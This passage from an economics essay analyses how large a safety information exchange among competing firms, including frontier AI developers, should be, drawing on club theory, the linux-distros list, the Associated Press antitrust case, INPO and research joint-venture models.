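Only the problems in the middle column can justify limiting membership. An exchange whose members complain of too many reports should filter them, hire checkers or set a standard for submissions. In 2024, one company sent most of the volume on Automated Indicator Sharing, so turning away a hundred other participants would have left most of it in place. Filtering that company's contributions would have reduced the volume far more, and the company could still have read everyone else's.

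Each swimmer in Buchanan's pool takes up about the same room, but new readers of shared information differ in how much they reduce candour, increase the risk of leaks and erode members' competitive advantage. An insurer that sells no AI models does not compete with the developers, though it may be careless with their secrets. A rival developer with excellent security adds little risk of a leak, but may profit from what it reads. How much a member crowds the exchange therefore depends on who it is, and an exchange that judges applicants one at a time can admit a harmless thirtieth member while refusing a harmful seventh. A fixed limit on membership makes more sense where the exchange cannot tell harmless applicants from harmful ones, or where existing members would stop speaking freely in any large group.

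## What it costs to leave firms out

An exchange that turns a firm away needs money, staff and rules to stop the information from reaching it by some other route. Even if that works perfectly, the firm goes without information that would have cost almost nothing to copy, and it may have an accident that the information would have prevented. The exclusion cost includes both the expense of keeping the firm out and the harm from its missing the information. Members probably notice the expense more readily, because it appears in their budgets.

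### Keeping information in

Each new member adds some work. Staff have to check that the applicant is who it claims to be and that it protects confidential information, and then both sides need a contract. If every pair of members signed its own agreement, six members would need 15 agreements and 30 would need 435, because n members make n(n − 1)/2 pairs. A central body avoids this by signing one agreement with each member.

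Other costs last as long as the exchange does. Someone must maintain the encrypted channels, revoke access for people who have left and investigate leaks. Controlling how members use a report is harder than controlling who can open it. The access log looks the same whether a developer opens a report about a jailbreak to repair its own safeguards or to learn how a rival's unreleased model behaves.

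People also carry information out when they change jobs. Suppose ten people at each of six member firms read the pooled reports, and one in ten changes jobs each year. Then six readers leave every year, some of them for firms outside the exchange. Their confidentiality agreements still bind them, but if an engineer tells her new colleagues to check the internet connection on their test machines, her former employer would struggle to prove she got the idea from a particular report. Some employers also make staff promise not to join a competitor, but California, home to several frontier AI developers, voids most such promises.

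A software update can reveal the flaw it fixes. Attackers compare the code before and after the update to work out what was wrong, and anyone still running the old version may then be in more danger than before the update came out. Similarly, if a jailbreak stops working on one company's AI model, people who used it may guess that the company knows about the weakness and try the same jailbreak on other models.

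### Coarse and fine exclusion

A club can also control how much its members use the good, though at a further cost. *Exclusion and the Theory of Clubs* (Helsley and Strange, 1991) compares two forms of exclusion. Under coarse exclusion, members pay only a membership fee and use the good as much as they like, while under fine exclusion they also pay for each use.

Fine exclusion prevents wasteful use, but it requires counting each use. If the six chemical firms that share the blast chamber pay only a flat fee, a firm will run a test that is worth 10 to it even when the delay costs the other firms 30. With three such tests per firm each year, the eighteen tests waste 20 each, or 360 in total, and a charge of 30 per test would stop them. Metering leaves the firms 160 better off if it costs 200 a year, but if it costs 500, they do better to accept the waste.

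Helsley and Strange showed that competing providers choose whichever regime is efficient, given what exclusion costs. This result depends on competition, because a provider that chooses an inefficient regime loses members to a rival that chooses better. A safety exchange may well have no competitor, so it would not face this pressure to choose efficiently.

Reading a report delays nobody, so an exchange has no reason to ration reading as the chemical firms might ration tests. It can still control access to each report separately, for example by releasing it only to members that can show they need it. This is closer to fine exclusion than to coarse. It reduces leaks but costs more, since staff have to judge every request. An exchange that can't afford this has to rely on its admission rule alone, and will probably want a stricter one.

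### How much secrecy is worth buying

No exchange can stop every leak, and it would be a mistake to try. *Exclusion and the Private Enforcement of Property-Rights* (Helsley and Strange, 1994) models a monopoly whose customers can either pay or use the good illegally. The monopoly chooses a price, a fine for illegal use and how closely to watch for it. Some illegal use continues both in the arrangement the monopoly chooses and in the one that would be best for everyone, and the monopoly excludes more than it should.

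The first result holds because catching the last few cheats costs more than it saves. Suppose an exchange has a 10% chance of a leak each year, a leak costs its members 400 in total, and each security audit costs 8 and halves the chance of a leak. The first audit reduces the expected loss by 20, the second by 10 and the third by 5. The members should pay for two audits and accept the remaining 2.5% chance of a leak.

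A small change to the example shows how members can exclude too much. Suppose half of that 400 is business the members would lose to rivals that profited from the leaked reports. Those rivals would gain what the members lost, so a leak costs the industry only 200. The first audit then saves 10 and the second saves 5, which is less than the audit costs. One audit would be best for the industry, but the members still buy two because they don't count what outsiders gain. In Helsley and Strange's model, the illegal users are customers rather than rivals, but the monopoly probably excludes too much for a similar reason.

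### Early warning among Linux distributors

Many organisations distribute their own versions of the free operating system Linux. These versions share most of their components, so one flaw can affect them all. Distributors on a private mailing list called linux-distros learn of a flaw before the public does, so that they can prepare a repair. Openwall, an open-source security project, runs the list and sets out its rules in *Operating system distribution security contact lists*. In 2025 the list had 21 members, including Red Hat, Debian, Ubuntu, Amazon and Microsoft, and several members compete with one another.

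An applicant must have users outside its own organisation and at least a year's public record of releasing repairs within ten days of a flaw becoming public. A distributor that takes months to repair a flaw would gain little from a week's notice, so refusing it does its users little harm. For the same reason, an applicant that merely rebuilds another distributor's system must show that early notice would speed up its repairs. The person who will join also needs someone to vouch for them, either an existing member or an outsider with years of activity on Openwall's public security list and no tie to the applicant. Applications are discussed on that public list, where anyone can comment.

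Members pay no fee but are expected to do some of the work. In 2025 Amazon's job was to watch public channels for leaks, and Gentoo's was to follow up on stalled reports. Several jobs had no backup. A member may tell colleagues about a flaw only if they need to know in order to prepare the repair or, in rare cases, to protect the distributor's most essential systems. It may not tell its customers, or even give them the repair without an explanation, because the repair would reveal the flaw. A member that leaks information must tell the list at once, investigate and report what it will do to prevent another leak.

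Openwall limits the period of silence, or embargo, to 14 days and prefers less than seven. The person who reported the flaw must then publish enough detail for everyone else to repair it.

Members of the list received 139 reports between January and October 2026, and the average embargo lasted 8.6 days (Openwall, 2026). Half of the embargoes lasted less than a week, but a few ran far past the list's limit. The longest, at almost 58 days, concerned a report that later appeared on the public list under the label "AI slop". The list received 91 reports in the first seven months of 2026, up from 44 in the same months of 2025 (Openwall, 2025).

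Distributors outside the list get the details when attackers do. Their users are exposed until those distributors build a fix, while members' users can install one immediately. The 14-day cap doesn't remove this disadvantage, but it does limit how long members know about a danger before everyone else does.

Embargoes also fail. In May 2026 members learned of a flaw named Dirty Frag, which let an ordinary user take control of a machine running any major Linux distribution. The embargo was meant to last five days, but the details were public within four hours. A week later, another planned embargo ended in less than four hours. Leaks can come from people who report flaws as well as from members. According to Slashdot's *Several Linux Kernel Vulnerabilities Accidentally Posted To Public Kernel Mailing List* (2026), a security team at Trend Micro appears to have sent several unfixed flaws in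 the kernel, the core of Linux, to the public list instead of the private one.

Critics of early-warning lists say that the lists always leak, and that software used by almost everyone has no natural group to warn first. Defenders reply that a week's notice to the largest distributors protects most users, and that a leak leaves people no worse off than if nobody had been warned. But a leak that nobody notices does leave people worse off, because an attacker who reads the list can exploit the flaw while everyone outside the list is unaware of the danger.

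Secrecy is also worth less when other people are likely to find the same flaw. If outsiders have a 1% chance of finding it on any given day, it has a 93% chance of still being secret after a week. If the daily chance is 20%, the chance of it still being secret falls to 21%. Linux kernel developers now treat flaws found with the help of AI as likely to be found by others too. *Linux kernel rewrites its security bug reporting rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that their security team saw several researchers find the same flaw, often on the same day. The developers concluded that keeping such a flaw private "would protect nobody", so they now publish the repair immediately, but still send exploit code to the maintainers in private.

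Red Hat takes a more cautious view. In *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse*, on the company's blog, Fox (2026) argues that AI's speed does not remove the need for a process that people run on trust. The two positions can be reconciled, because a flaw that takes rare skill to find can stay secret for longer than one that any researcher's AI tool will soon find. An exchange could reasonably base the length of each embargo on how soon someone else would find the same flaw.

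### The legal cost of shutting out rivals

Competitors that pool information and refuse to share it with other competitors may also break the law. The leading American case is *Associated Press et al. v. United States* (1945). The Associated Press, or AP, was a cooperative of more than 1,200 newspapers that collected news jointly and shared the cost. Its by-laws required members to give AP the news from their own districts and barred them from giving that news to any other agency or publisher. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld a lower court's ruling that AP's rules for admitting members violated the Sherman Act, the main American law against restraints of trade.

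The rules treated rivals differently from other applicants. AP's directors could elect an applicant that competed with no existing member, and charge it nothing. If the applicant would compete with a member and the member objected, the applicant needed a majority vote of the membership. It also had to pay a tenth of everything AP had collected from the applicant's competitors in that market since 1900. To join AP, a newspaper entering the New York morning market would have had to pay about $1.43 million. AP's members had at least 1,179 of the country's 1,803 English-language dailies, and those sold 83% of all copies.

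In club theory terms, AP was charging newcomers for crowding, because a local rival made the news less valuable to the paper that already had it. The lower court found that the payments were meant to compensate members for this loss. A new rival hurt existing members but gave readers more newspapers to choose from, and the law protects that choice. An exchange that wants to limit its membership can therefore justify the limit far more safely by citing leaks or loss of candour than by citing lost competitive advantage.

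The Associated Press (AP) argued that other agencies also sold news, so nobody strictly needed AP's. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this argument because a rule can restrain trade without putting a competitor out of business. It also repeated an older ruling that nobody can evade the Sherman Act "by good motives", so a safety information exchange that kept out a rival could not rely on its concern for safety as a complete defence.

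The remedy still let AP restrict admission, as long as an applicant's competitors had no power over the conditions and AP did not consider how admitting the applicant would affect competition with existing members. The lower court did not find the ban on supplying outsiders illegal by itself, and suspended it only until AP changed its admission rules. So competitors can keep a pool of information to themselves if an applicant's rivals do not control admission.

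Later courts have given clubs somewhat more room. In 1985 the Supreme Court held that expelling a firm from a buyers' cooperative is not automatically illegal, unless the cooperative dominates its market or controls something firms need to compete. In 2022 a federal appeals court distinguished an association of foreign entertainment journalists from AP, noting that AP had explicitly excluded competitors and forbidden members to deal with outsiders, according to Syfert's *Associated Press v. United States*, a digest of later rulings. A club of competing AI developers would have to take these cases into account.

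The legal burden of excluding firms from a safety exchange consists mostly of precautions. The exchange needs written membership criteria unrelated to competition, and someone other than the applicant's rivals to apply them. The linux-distros list does much of this with little effort by publishing its criteria and discussing applications in public.

### What an outsider's accident costs the members

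Suppose seven firms run the same hazardous process, and six of them share safety information. A firm has a 1% chance of an accident each year without the information and a 0.5% chance with it. An accident at any firm costs every firm 500 through lost trust and tighter rules.

Giving the information to the seventh firm cuts the chance of an accident there by half a percentage point. That saves each of the six members 0.5% of 500, or 2.5 a year, for a total of 15 a year. The members should therefore be willing to pay up to 15 a year between them for the seventh firm to have the information. If a report costs nothing to copy, they should give the seventh firm a copy for free.

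The seventh firm also gains only 2.5 from joining. If the members charged it 3 a year, it would stay out, and they would lose 15 by trying to collect 3. If it also had to spend 10 a year to act on the reports, it would ignore them even if they were free. The members could then pay it 8 to act on them and still be 7 better off, so the right joining fee can be negative.

No single member has much reason to make this payment, because each would save only 2.5 and would lose 5.5 by paying the 8 alone. The members have to act together, and the exchange already gives them a way to split the cost.

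People outside the industry may lose more than the industry does. If the accident also cost them 2,000, keeping the seventh firm out would cost them 10 a year. Adding the 15 lost by the members and the 2.5 lost by the excluded firm brings the total to 27.5 a year. If the members expected admitting the firm to cost them 20 in leaks and lost advantage, they would refuse it, even though admitting it would be better overall.

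If the accident also brought each member more than 500 in business from new customers, the members would be better off not informing the seventh firm, and only people outside the exchange would have a reason to object.

### When protection depends on the neighbours

One firm's failure can directly damage another. An airline may screen every bag its own passengers check and still lose an aircraft to a bomb in a bag transferred from another airline. The bomb that destroyed an airliner over Lockerbie in 1988 had arrived on a connecting flight. In *Interdependent Security* (2003), Kunreuther and Heal asked whether firms in this position have enough reason to protect themselves.

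Suppose a firm without protection has a chance p of causing itself a disaster that costs L. Each unprotected neighbour has a chance q of causing it the same disaster, and a firm can be ruined only once. Protection removes the firm's own risk but not the risk from its neighbours. It therefore helps only when no neighbour brings about the disaster anyway. With k unprotected neighbours, protection is worth:

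pL(1 − q)^k

Suppose there are six firms, L is 1,000, both p and q are 10%, and protection costs 70.

| Unprotected neighbours | What protection is worth to a firm |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 1 | 90 |
| 2 | 81 |
| 3 | 73 |
| 4 | 66 |
| 5 | 59 |

If the other five firms protect themselves, the sixth can gain 100 by spending 70, so it does the same. If none of the others does, it would gain only 59 by spending 70, so it doesn't either. Either situation can persist indefinitely, but the second is far worse. Each firm pays 70 when all six protect themselves and faces an expected loss of 469 when none does. Kunreuther and Heal found these two outcomes, in which either every firm protects itself or none does, over a wide range of costs and risks.

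Persuading a few firms to protect themselves can tip the rest into doing the same. If someone persuaded two of the six, each of the other four would have three unprotected neighbours. Protection would then be worth 73 to each of them, and they would all pay for it. According to Wharton Magazine's *at risk*, Kunreuther and Heal would persuade firms with a combination of regulation, insurance and third-party inspections. In an earlier version of the paper, they also mention industry associations as a way to coordinate firms.

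In the model, leaving firms out can also make safety information less useful to those who have it, a cost missing from the example of the seventh firm. Suppose firms need the pooled information to protect themselves. An exchange of three of the six firms works because each member has three unprotected neighbours and gains 73 from protection that costs 70. In an exchange of two, each member has four unprotected neighbours and would gain only 66, so the two would swap reports but not act on them.

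This reasoning suits hazards that spread from firm to firm, such as a computer intrusion that reaches a company through its supplier. Kunreuther and Heal point out that protection against theft works differently. A visible burglar alarm may send the burglar next door, so a household can be safer when its neighbour has no alarm. If people who attack AI models also move on to less protected targets, developers that kept a collection of jailbreaks to themselves might have fewer attacks on their own models, while the public would be no safer.

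### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

A firm that lacks safety information can harm the rest of its industry, as American nuclear firms learned in March 1979. At the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, a relief valve stuck open and cooling water escaped. The operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the reactor core melted.

Eighteen months before the accident at Three Mile Island, a relief valve stuck open in the same way at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, whose reactor came from the same manufacturer. The operators there also cut back the emergency cooling, but the reactor was running at low power and somebody closed a backup valve in time to prevent any damage. An engineer at the manufacturer urged the company to warn its other customers. It had not sent a warning by the time of the accident at Three Mile Island.

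The accident at Three Mile Island harmed every nuclear operator in the country. The regulator paused new licences and ordered changes at other plants, and the public grew more hostile to nuclear power. If an accident causes more damage than the plant's own insurance covers, federal law now requires the operators of all other large reactors to contribute to the bill. The maximum contribution is more than 100 million dollars per reactor.

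US nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, and every company that runs a commercial nuclear plant in the country belongs to it. INPO collects reports of faults and near misses, works out which ones matter and sends the lessons to all the plants. It also sends teams, which include staff from other operators, to inspect and grade each plant. The grades are confidential, but the companies' chief executives hear them at a private meeting, and the industry's mutual insurer considers them when it sets premiums.

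INPO therefore admits every operator but keeps its information from the public. It used to give the regulator incident reports on condition that they stayed private, and in 1992 a federal appeals court allowed the regulator to refuse a campaign group's request for them. Expelling a careless operator would make little sense even as a punishment, because the operator could still have an accident and would know less about how to avoid one. INPO relies instead on embarrassment, money and pressure on company boards.

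The industry's record improved a great deal after 1979, with unplanned automatic shutdowns at a typical reactor falling from several a year in 1980 to fewer than one. INPO doesn't deserve all the credit, because the regulator also became much stricter and operators gained experience. Membership didn't prevent every serious lapse either. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse found that acid had eaten through most of the thickness of the reactor vessel's steel lid.

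Nuclear operators could also be open with one another more easily than most firms could. In 1979 nearly all of them were electricity companies with regional monopolies, so a utility in Ohio lost no customers by helping one in Pennsylvania. Frontier AI developers, by contrast, compete for the same customers. The case for including every firm is strongest when an accident at one damages all the others and the firms hardly compete, and the American nuclear industry met both conditions unusually well.

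### When the outsider would misuse or leak the information

Some applicants are dangerous enough to refuse. A firm might use a shared collection of jailbreaks to attack a rival's model, or sell what it reads. More often it would be careless. In the seven-firm example, admitting the seventh saves each member 2.5 a year. Suppose a leak would cost each member 200, because attackers would learn of flaws the members had not yet fixed. Admitting the firm then benefits members only if it adds less than 1.25 percentage points to the yearly chance of a leak. By the leak formula, that increase is slightly smaller than the newcomer's own chance of leaking.

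The savings may also be smaller than they look, because a firm that learns how to halve the risk of each product it releases might then release twice as many. Its yearly risk of an accident would stay at 1%, and the members would have risked a leak without making an accident less likely.

Members often can't tell which applicants are careless. Suppose one applicant in ten has a 20% chance of leaking each year, and the others never leak. The careless applicant costs each member an expected 40 a year. Admitting an unknown applicant therefore saves each member 2.5 a year but adds an average leak cost of 4, for a net loss of 1.5. Members who can't vet applicants would do better to refuse everyone than to admit everyone, though they would lose the benefit of the nine safe applicants. If they could identify the careless applicant and admit the rest, each member would gain an average of 2.25 a year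 per applicant, so vetting is worth up to 13.5 a year per applicant to the six members together.

An exchange can admit a firm later, but it can't take back what a member has already read. This favours caution with an applicant that the members know little about, though they lose 15 for each year they wait if the applicant turns out to be safe.

The exchange can often give a firm it doesn't admit a second version of a report, which explains how to repair the fault but not how to exploit it. Suppose a firm has a 3% chance of leaking each year, and giving it full access would save each member 2.5 but cost each member 6. Suppose also that the repair alone gives the firm most of the benefit, so that each member still saves 2, and that a leak of the repair would cost each member only 20. The expected cost of a leak is then 0.6 per member, so each member gains 1.4. The six members together gain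 8.4, so the second version is worth writing if it costs less than that.

Gravel and Poitevin (2019), in *Optimal provision of a public good with costly exclusion*, studied how to supply a shared good in more than one quantity when each quantity costs extra to produce. They found that the best arrangement often gives different people different quantities despite the added expense, at least when the authority supplying the good has imperfect information. Software developers already do something similar by splitting a report into parts. Someone who reports a flaw to linux-distros must publish a description that lets everyone repair it, but may hold back the exploit code, which Openwall encourages them to release within 30 days.

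## How many members a safety exchange should have

In Buchanan's example of a swimming club, each new member lowers the others' share of the cost but makes the pool more crowded. A new member of a safety exchange also adds to what the group shares, because it brings the flaws it has found. The best size for an exchange therefore depends on cost, crowding, and how much a newcomer knows that the existing members don't.

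### When the members supply the pool

Suppose the firms in an industry run similar systems with the same flaws, and each firm working alone finds a share p of them. If the firms search independently, a given flaw escapes one firm with probability 1 − p and escapes all of n firms with probability (1 − p)^n. Together they find this share of the flaws:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 0.3, one firm finds 30% of the flaws, two find 51% and eight find 94%. The second firm adds 21 percentage points, but a ninth would add less than two.

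Let knowing every flaw be worth 100 to each firm. Running the exchange costs 12, which the members split equally, and each member loses 2 for every other member, through leaks and lost candour. A firm on its own already has knowledge worth 30, so its net gain from belonging to an exchange of n members is:

100 × (1 − 0.7^n) − 30 − 12/n − 2(n − 1)

| Members | Value of flaws known, each | Share of fixed cost, each | Lost to crowding, each | Net gain, each | Net gain, all members |
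|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 51.0 | 6.0 | 2 | 13.0 | 26 |
| 4 | 76.0 | 3.0 | 6 | 37.0 | 148 |
| 6 | 88.2 | 2.0 | 10 | 46.2 | 277 |
| 8 | 94.2 | 1.5 | 14 | 48.7 | 390 |
| 9 | 96.0 | 1.3 | 16 | 48.6 | 438 |
| 10 | 97.2 | 1.2 | 18 | 48.0 | 480 |
| 14 | 99.3 | 0.9 | 26 | 42.5 | 595 |
| 18 | 99.8 | 0.7 | 34 | 35.2 | 633 |
| 20 | 99.9 | 0.6 | 38 | 31.3 | 626 |

Each member does best with eight. The membership condition now has an extra term, because n members should admit another firm as long as

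30 × 0.7^n + 12/(n(n + 1)) > 2

The first term is the value of the flaws that only the newcomer has found, and the second is the saving on the fixed cost. An eighth firm brings each of the other seven 2.5 in new flaws and 0.2 in savings, which is more than the 2 each loses by admitting it. A ninth would bring 1.7 and 0.2, slightly less than the loss. The fixed cost has little effect on the best size, which would still be eight if the exchange cost nothing to run. The chemical firms, by contrast, would have no reason to share a blast chamber if it were free.

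The more flaws a firm finds, the larger an exchange can be and still benefit from admitting it. An exchange with eight members would accept a ninth that found 32% of the flaws, but not one that found 30%. A firm that found only 10% would be worth admitting as the sixth member but not as the seventh.

### The members' best size and society's

The ninth firm would gain 48.6 by joining, but the eight members have no reason to admit it unless it compensates them, because its arrival would reduce each member's gain by 0.1. If the industry can have only one exchange, the firms' total gain keeps rising until there are 18 members. If informing a firm also spares strangers harm worth 10, the best size for everyone together rises from 18 to 21, but the members would still choose eight.

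The conflict shrinks when members suffer from one another's accidents. If each informed firm spares every member a loss of 1, by protecting public trust or keeping regulation lighter, the members' preferred size rises to ten. At 1.5 it is twelve, and at 2 or more the members want every firm to join, because each newcomer then spares them at least as much loss as it adds through crowding. Competition has the opposite effect. If each informed rival takes 4 worth of business from every member and spares them nothing, their preferred size falls to five.

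Dividing an exchange does more damage than dividing most clubs. If eight firms split into two exchanges of four, each firm gains 37.0 instead of 48.7. The members of each exchange would know 76% of the flaws, and they would be worse off than in one exchange of eight even if both exchanges were free to run. Six chemical firms that share a blast chamber would also lose by splitting into two groups of three, but only because they would have to pay for a second chamber. If a grant paid for it, they would be better off apart, since the queues would be shorter.

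The loss disappears in a bigger industry. Sixteen firms would gain 48.7 each in two exchanges of eight, compared with 38.9 each in one exchange of sixteen. Buchanan's assumption that people can copy a club is therefore reasonable for an industry with many firms that each know a good deal, but it fails in an industry of six or eight firms.

### When firms find the same flaws, or different ones

Independent search lies between two extremes. At one, every firm finds the same 30% of the flaws, so firms learn nothing from sharing and the exchange only costs money. At the other, no two firms ever find the same flaw, so four firms together know all the flaws.

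| What each firm finds | Best size | Net gain, each |
|---|---|---|
| The same flaws as every other firm | No exchange | 0 |
| Half of its flaws are ones that every firm finds, and it finds the rest independently | 11 | 38.9 |
| All of its flaws independently | 8 | 48.7 |
| Flaws that no other firm finds | 4 | 61.0 |

Overlap between firms' findings makes an exchange less valuable but can make its best size larger. When firms know very different things, a few of them cover all the known flaws, and further members only add crowding. When their findings partly overlap, each new member adds less, but more flaws remain for the next one to contribute. If almost all their findings overlap, the exchange is no longer worth running.

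The result in the fourth row depends on each firm knowing a large share of the flaws. If twenty firms each knew a different 5% of the flaws, the exchange would need all twenty, and each would gain 56.4.

### How much do security firms' findings overlap?

Some of the closest measurements come from threat intelligence, the trade in information about attackers. In *Reading the Tea Leaves*, Li, Dunn and colleagues compared 47 feeds of internet addresses that suppliers had linked to attacks. Some came from Facebook's ThreatExchange, a closed platform where hundreds of organisations share such data. Between December 2017 and July 2018, 73% of the addresses reported for scanning other people's networks appeared in only one feed. The figure was 88% for addresses reported for guessing passwords, and more than 97% in the other four categories.

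A few feeds were largely redundant. One small list of password-guessing addresses shared 93% of its entries with a much larger list, where they had usually appeared first. A member contributing the small list would add almost nothing to an exchange that already had the larger one.

Expensive sources overlap just as little. *A different cup of TI* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020) compared data from two leading commercial vendors, in a market where the top suppliers charge roughly 100,000 to 650,000 dollars a year. For the 22 groups of attackers that both vendors claimed to track, on average only 2.5% to 4.0% of the indicators appeared in both vendors' data, depending on the type of indicator. Those shared indicators appeared in one vendor's data more than a month before the other's on average, though this estimate is based on only a few dozen indicators.

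Overlap can also give a rough estimate of p. If two firms search independently, a firm that finds 13% of all flaws should find about 13% of the flaws that the other firm finds. In Bouwman and colleagues' wider comparison, 13.0% of the first vendor's indicators also appeared in the second vendor's data, and 1.3% of the second's appeared in the first's. By this reasoning, the second vendor saw about 13% of all indicators and the first about 1%. An exchange could estimate its members' coverage in the same way if they submitted their findings before reading anyone else's.

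Values of p this low change the calculation substantially. If p is 0.03 and the other figures in the example stay the same, the best exchange would have 15 members, who would know 37% of the flaws and gain only 4.9 each. It would take 94 such firms to know as large a share of the flaws as eight firms do when p is 0.3. A small exchange of poorly informed firms may therefore seem useful to its members, because nearly every report is new to them, while still missing most of the flaws.

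Attack indicators are an imperfect guide to flaws, though. Vendors watch different customers' networks, so their searches are not independent, and an address that attackers use against one target may never touch another. Low overlap may reflect these differences as well as poor coverage. High overlap can also mislead, because suppliers pass data to one another. Galloway, Chang and colleagues traced this sharing in *Actively Understanding the Dynamics and Risks of the Threat Intelligence Ecosystem* (2026) by planting recognisable network addresses in files and watching where the addresses turned up.

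Flaws in shared technology probably overlap more. In 2026 a single supplier's fault affected several AI developers' hacking tests at once, and Linux maintainers received reports of the same flaw from different researchers on the same day. AI tools that search in similar ways may increase the overlap. But if developers' models and safeguards differ, an exchange could still give each of them a lot of new information.

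Firms may also care less about coverage than the example assumes. Bouwman and colleagues interviewed 14 professionals who used paid threat intelligence and found that gaps in coverage worried them less than wasted analyst time. They liked small, carefully chosen sets of indicators, even though these could miss more attacks. If the last few flaws are worth much less to a firm than the first few, the best exchange is smaller than the table suggests.

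### Rivals that share security information

The coverage formula assumes that members keep searching. In the example, a lone firm's search brings it knowledge worth 30. In an exchange of eight, the same search adds only 2.5 to what the firm would learn from the other seven, since they will have found most of the flaws. If searching costs 5, the firm is better off stopping and reading the others' reports, but if every member does this, there will be no new reports to read. At that cost, six is the largest exchange in which every member would choose to keep searching.

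Economists have reached different conclusions about how rivals respond to this temptation. Gordon and colleagues showed in a 2003 model that sharing can lead firms to spend less on security. Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, found that sharing and spending can reinforce each other when customers notice how secure a firm is.

In one model, two firms sell competing products. Each decides how much to spend on security and what fraction of its security information to share, and then sets its price. A firm that shares more risks losing customers if news of its breaches leaks. Sharing also helps the firm's rival, which saves money on security and has more confident customers. Because its customers are more confident, the rival raises its price, which lets the firm raise its own without losing as many buyers. Firms therefore share partly to avoid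 a price war. A price war would hurt more when the products are closer substitutes, so closer rivals share more. Large firms also share more than small ones, because better security pays off on more sales.

Market forecasts were also worth more to firms that compete on price when their rivals had them. But Gal-Or and Ghose's result depends on customers rewarding the exchange. If sharing made customers trust the products less, neither firm would share anything. The incentive to share is also weaker when the information cuts the rival's cost per unit, because the rival can then lower its price.

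Even when customers do reward sharing, the firms share too little. In a simple version of the model, security spending is fixed and the cost of leaks rises with the square of the fraction shared. Let r be the number of customers a firm gains when its rival raises its price by 1, divided by the number it loses when it raises its own price by 1. Each firm then shares r/2 times the fraction that would maximize the two firms' combined sales. If that fraction is 40%, each firm shares 10% when r is 0.5 and 18% when r is 0.9. Since r is always below 1, each firm always shares less than half of the fraction that would be best for both.

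An exchange that set its members' sharing and spending to maximise their joint profit would raise both, but by less than is best for society, because it would ignore the benefit to customers. Gal-Or and Ghose conclude that governments should encourage competitors to cooperate on security, as long as the cooperation doesn't extend to prices. Customers could be worse off if members used their meetings to fix prices.

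### Why members stop short of the whole industry

Gal-Or and Ghose's model has only two firms, so it cannot show how many firms an exchange should have. Research on joint ventures is closer to this question because firms that pool their research, like members of a safety exchange, supply the good they share. In *Equilibrium and Optimal Size of a Research Joint Venture in an Oligopoly*, Poyago-Theotoky (1995) studied firms that invest in research to cut their production costs. She found that members usually choose a venture smaller than the socially best one, which includes every firm.

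Yi (1998), in *Endogenous formation of joint ventures with efficiency gains*, points out that when a firm joins a large venture, each existing member gains access to one more firm's knowledge, while the newcomer gains access to the knowledge of every member. The newcomer's costs therefore fall much further than the members' costs, which makes it a tougher competitor.

A version of one of Yi's examples shows the effect. Eight firms sell the same product, and the price falls by 1 for each extra unit they sell in total. A firm's cost per unit falls by 1 for each firm whose knowledge it can use, including its own. The most any customer would pay is 60 above the cost of a firm with no knowledge at all. The last column is the difference between what customers would be willing to pay and what they do pay.

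| Members | Profit, each member | Profit, each outsider | Profit, all eight firms | Gain to customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No venture | – | 45.9 | 367 | 1470 |
| 5 | 73.2 | 20.8 | 428 | 1593 |
| 6 | 71.3 | 11.9 | 452 | 1656 |
| 7 | 65.8 | 4.5 | 465 | 1734 |
| 8 | 57.1 | – | 457 | 1827 |

Members do best when five firms belong, but customers gain most when all eight do. In this example, the best size for members is always half the number of firms in the industry plus one.

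An excluded firm can't always pay its way into an exchange. With seven members, the eighth firm would gain 52.6 by joining and the others would lose 60.9 between them, so its gain wouldn't cover their loss. The industry as a whole loses because cheaper production lowers the price, which benefits customers. Yi shows that firms can still have a motive to exclude others even when they are free to pay one another.

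Coordination costs widen the gap between the venture size that members choose and the size that is best for society. Falvey, Poyago-Theotoky and Teerasuwannajak (2006), in *Coordination Costs*, simulated ventures whose research became more expensive as they added members. In an industry of eight firms with no coordination costs, members chose a venture of five, while seven was best for society. When each member's research cost rose in proportion to the number of members, they chose four, but seven was still best for society. With twenty firms, the same costs reduced the members' choice from eleven to eight, while the best size for society stayed at sixteen. Coordination costs are common in practice, according to interviews with participants in joint projects in the car industry, one of whom complained of having to schedule meetings a year ahead.

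These simulations allow only one venture. Falvey and colleagues suspected that members would accept more partners if the excluded firms could form their own venture, and in the eight-firm example they would. If the three outsiders pooled their knowledge, each of the five members would earn 62.2 instead of 73.2. With six members and a rival venture of two, each member would earn 67.6, so the members' preferred size rises from five to six.

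These models all concern knowledge that makes production cheaper. The pressure to keep rivals out should be weaker when members share fixes for common hazards than when they share test results or methods that help a developer release a more capable AI model sooner.

### When a group holds together

A group may be the size its members prefer and still not last. Economists often test this with two conditions from *On the stability of collusive price leadership* (d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues, 1983). A group is internally stable if no member would gain by leaving, and externally stable if no outsider would gain by joining.

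d'Aspremont and colleagues studied cartels, groups of firms that agree to keep prices high. Firms outside the cartel charge the same high price without having to limit their sales, so they earn more than the members do. This gives members a reason to leave, but if there are only a few firms, one departure lowers the price enough to hurt the firm that left. d'Aspremont and colleagues proved that some stable size always exists when the number of firms is finite. One can find it by starting with a single firm and adding others for as long as an outsider would gain by joining. In their example, the stable cartel had three members in any industry with more than three firms.

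When an exchange keeps its information secret, outsiders do worse than members. In the coverage example, each member of an exchange of eight gains 48.7, and an outsider gains nothing. No member wants to leave, but every outsider wants to join, so an exchange of eight passes the external test only if its members can refuse applicants. If membership were open, firms would keep joining until there were 35 members, each gaining only 1.7 because crowding would have removed nearly all the benefit.

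Open admission does better in Yi's model, where it leads the whole industry to join, which is also the best result for society. The difference is that Yi's ventures have no crowding. Whether open admission would help or ruin an exchange therefore depends on whether newcomers make the pool itself less valuable to other members or only reduce those members' lead over their rivals.

Leaks change the incentives again, because outsiders can learn from the pool without joining. If outsiders soon pick up four-fifths of the pooled flaws they don't already know, a firm that leaves an exchange of eight would gain 51.4, compared with 48.7 if it stayed. The exchange would shrink to five members, at which size no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. If the exchange published everything, no size above one would be stable, because outsiders would get the same information as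 members and bear none of the cost.

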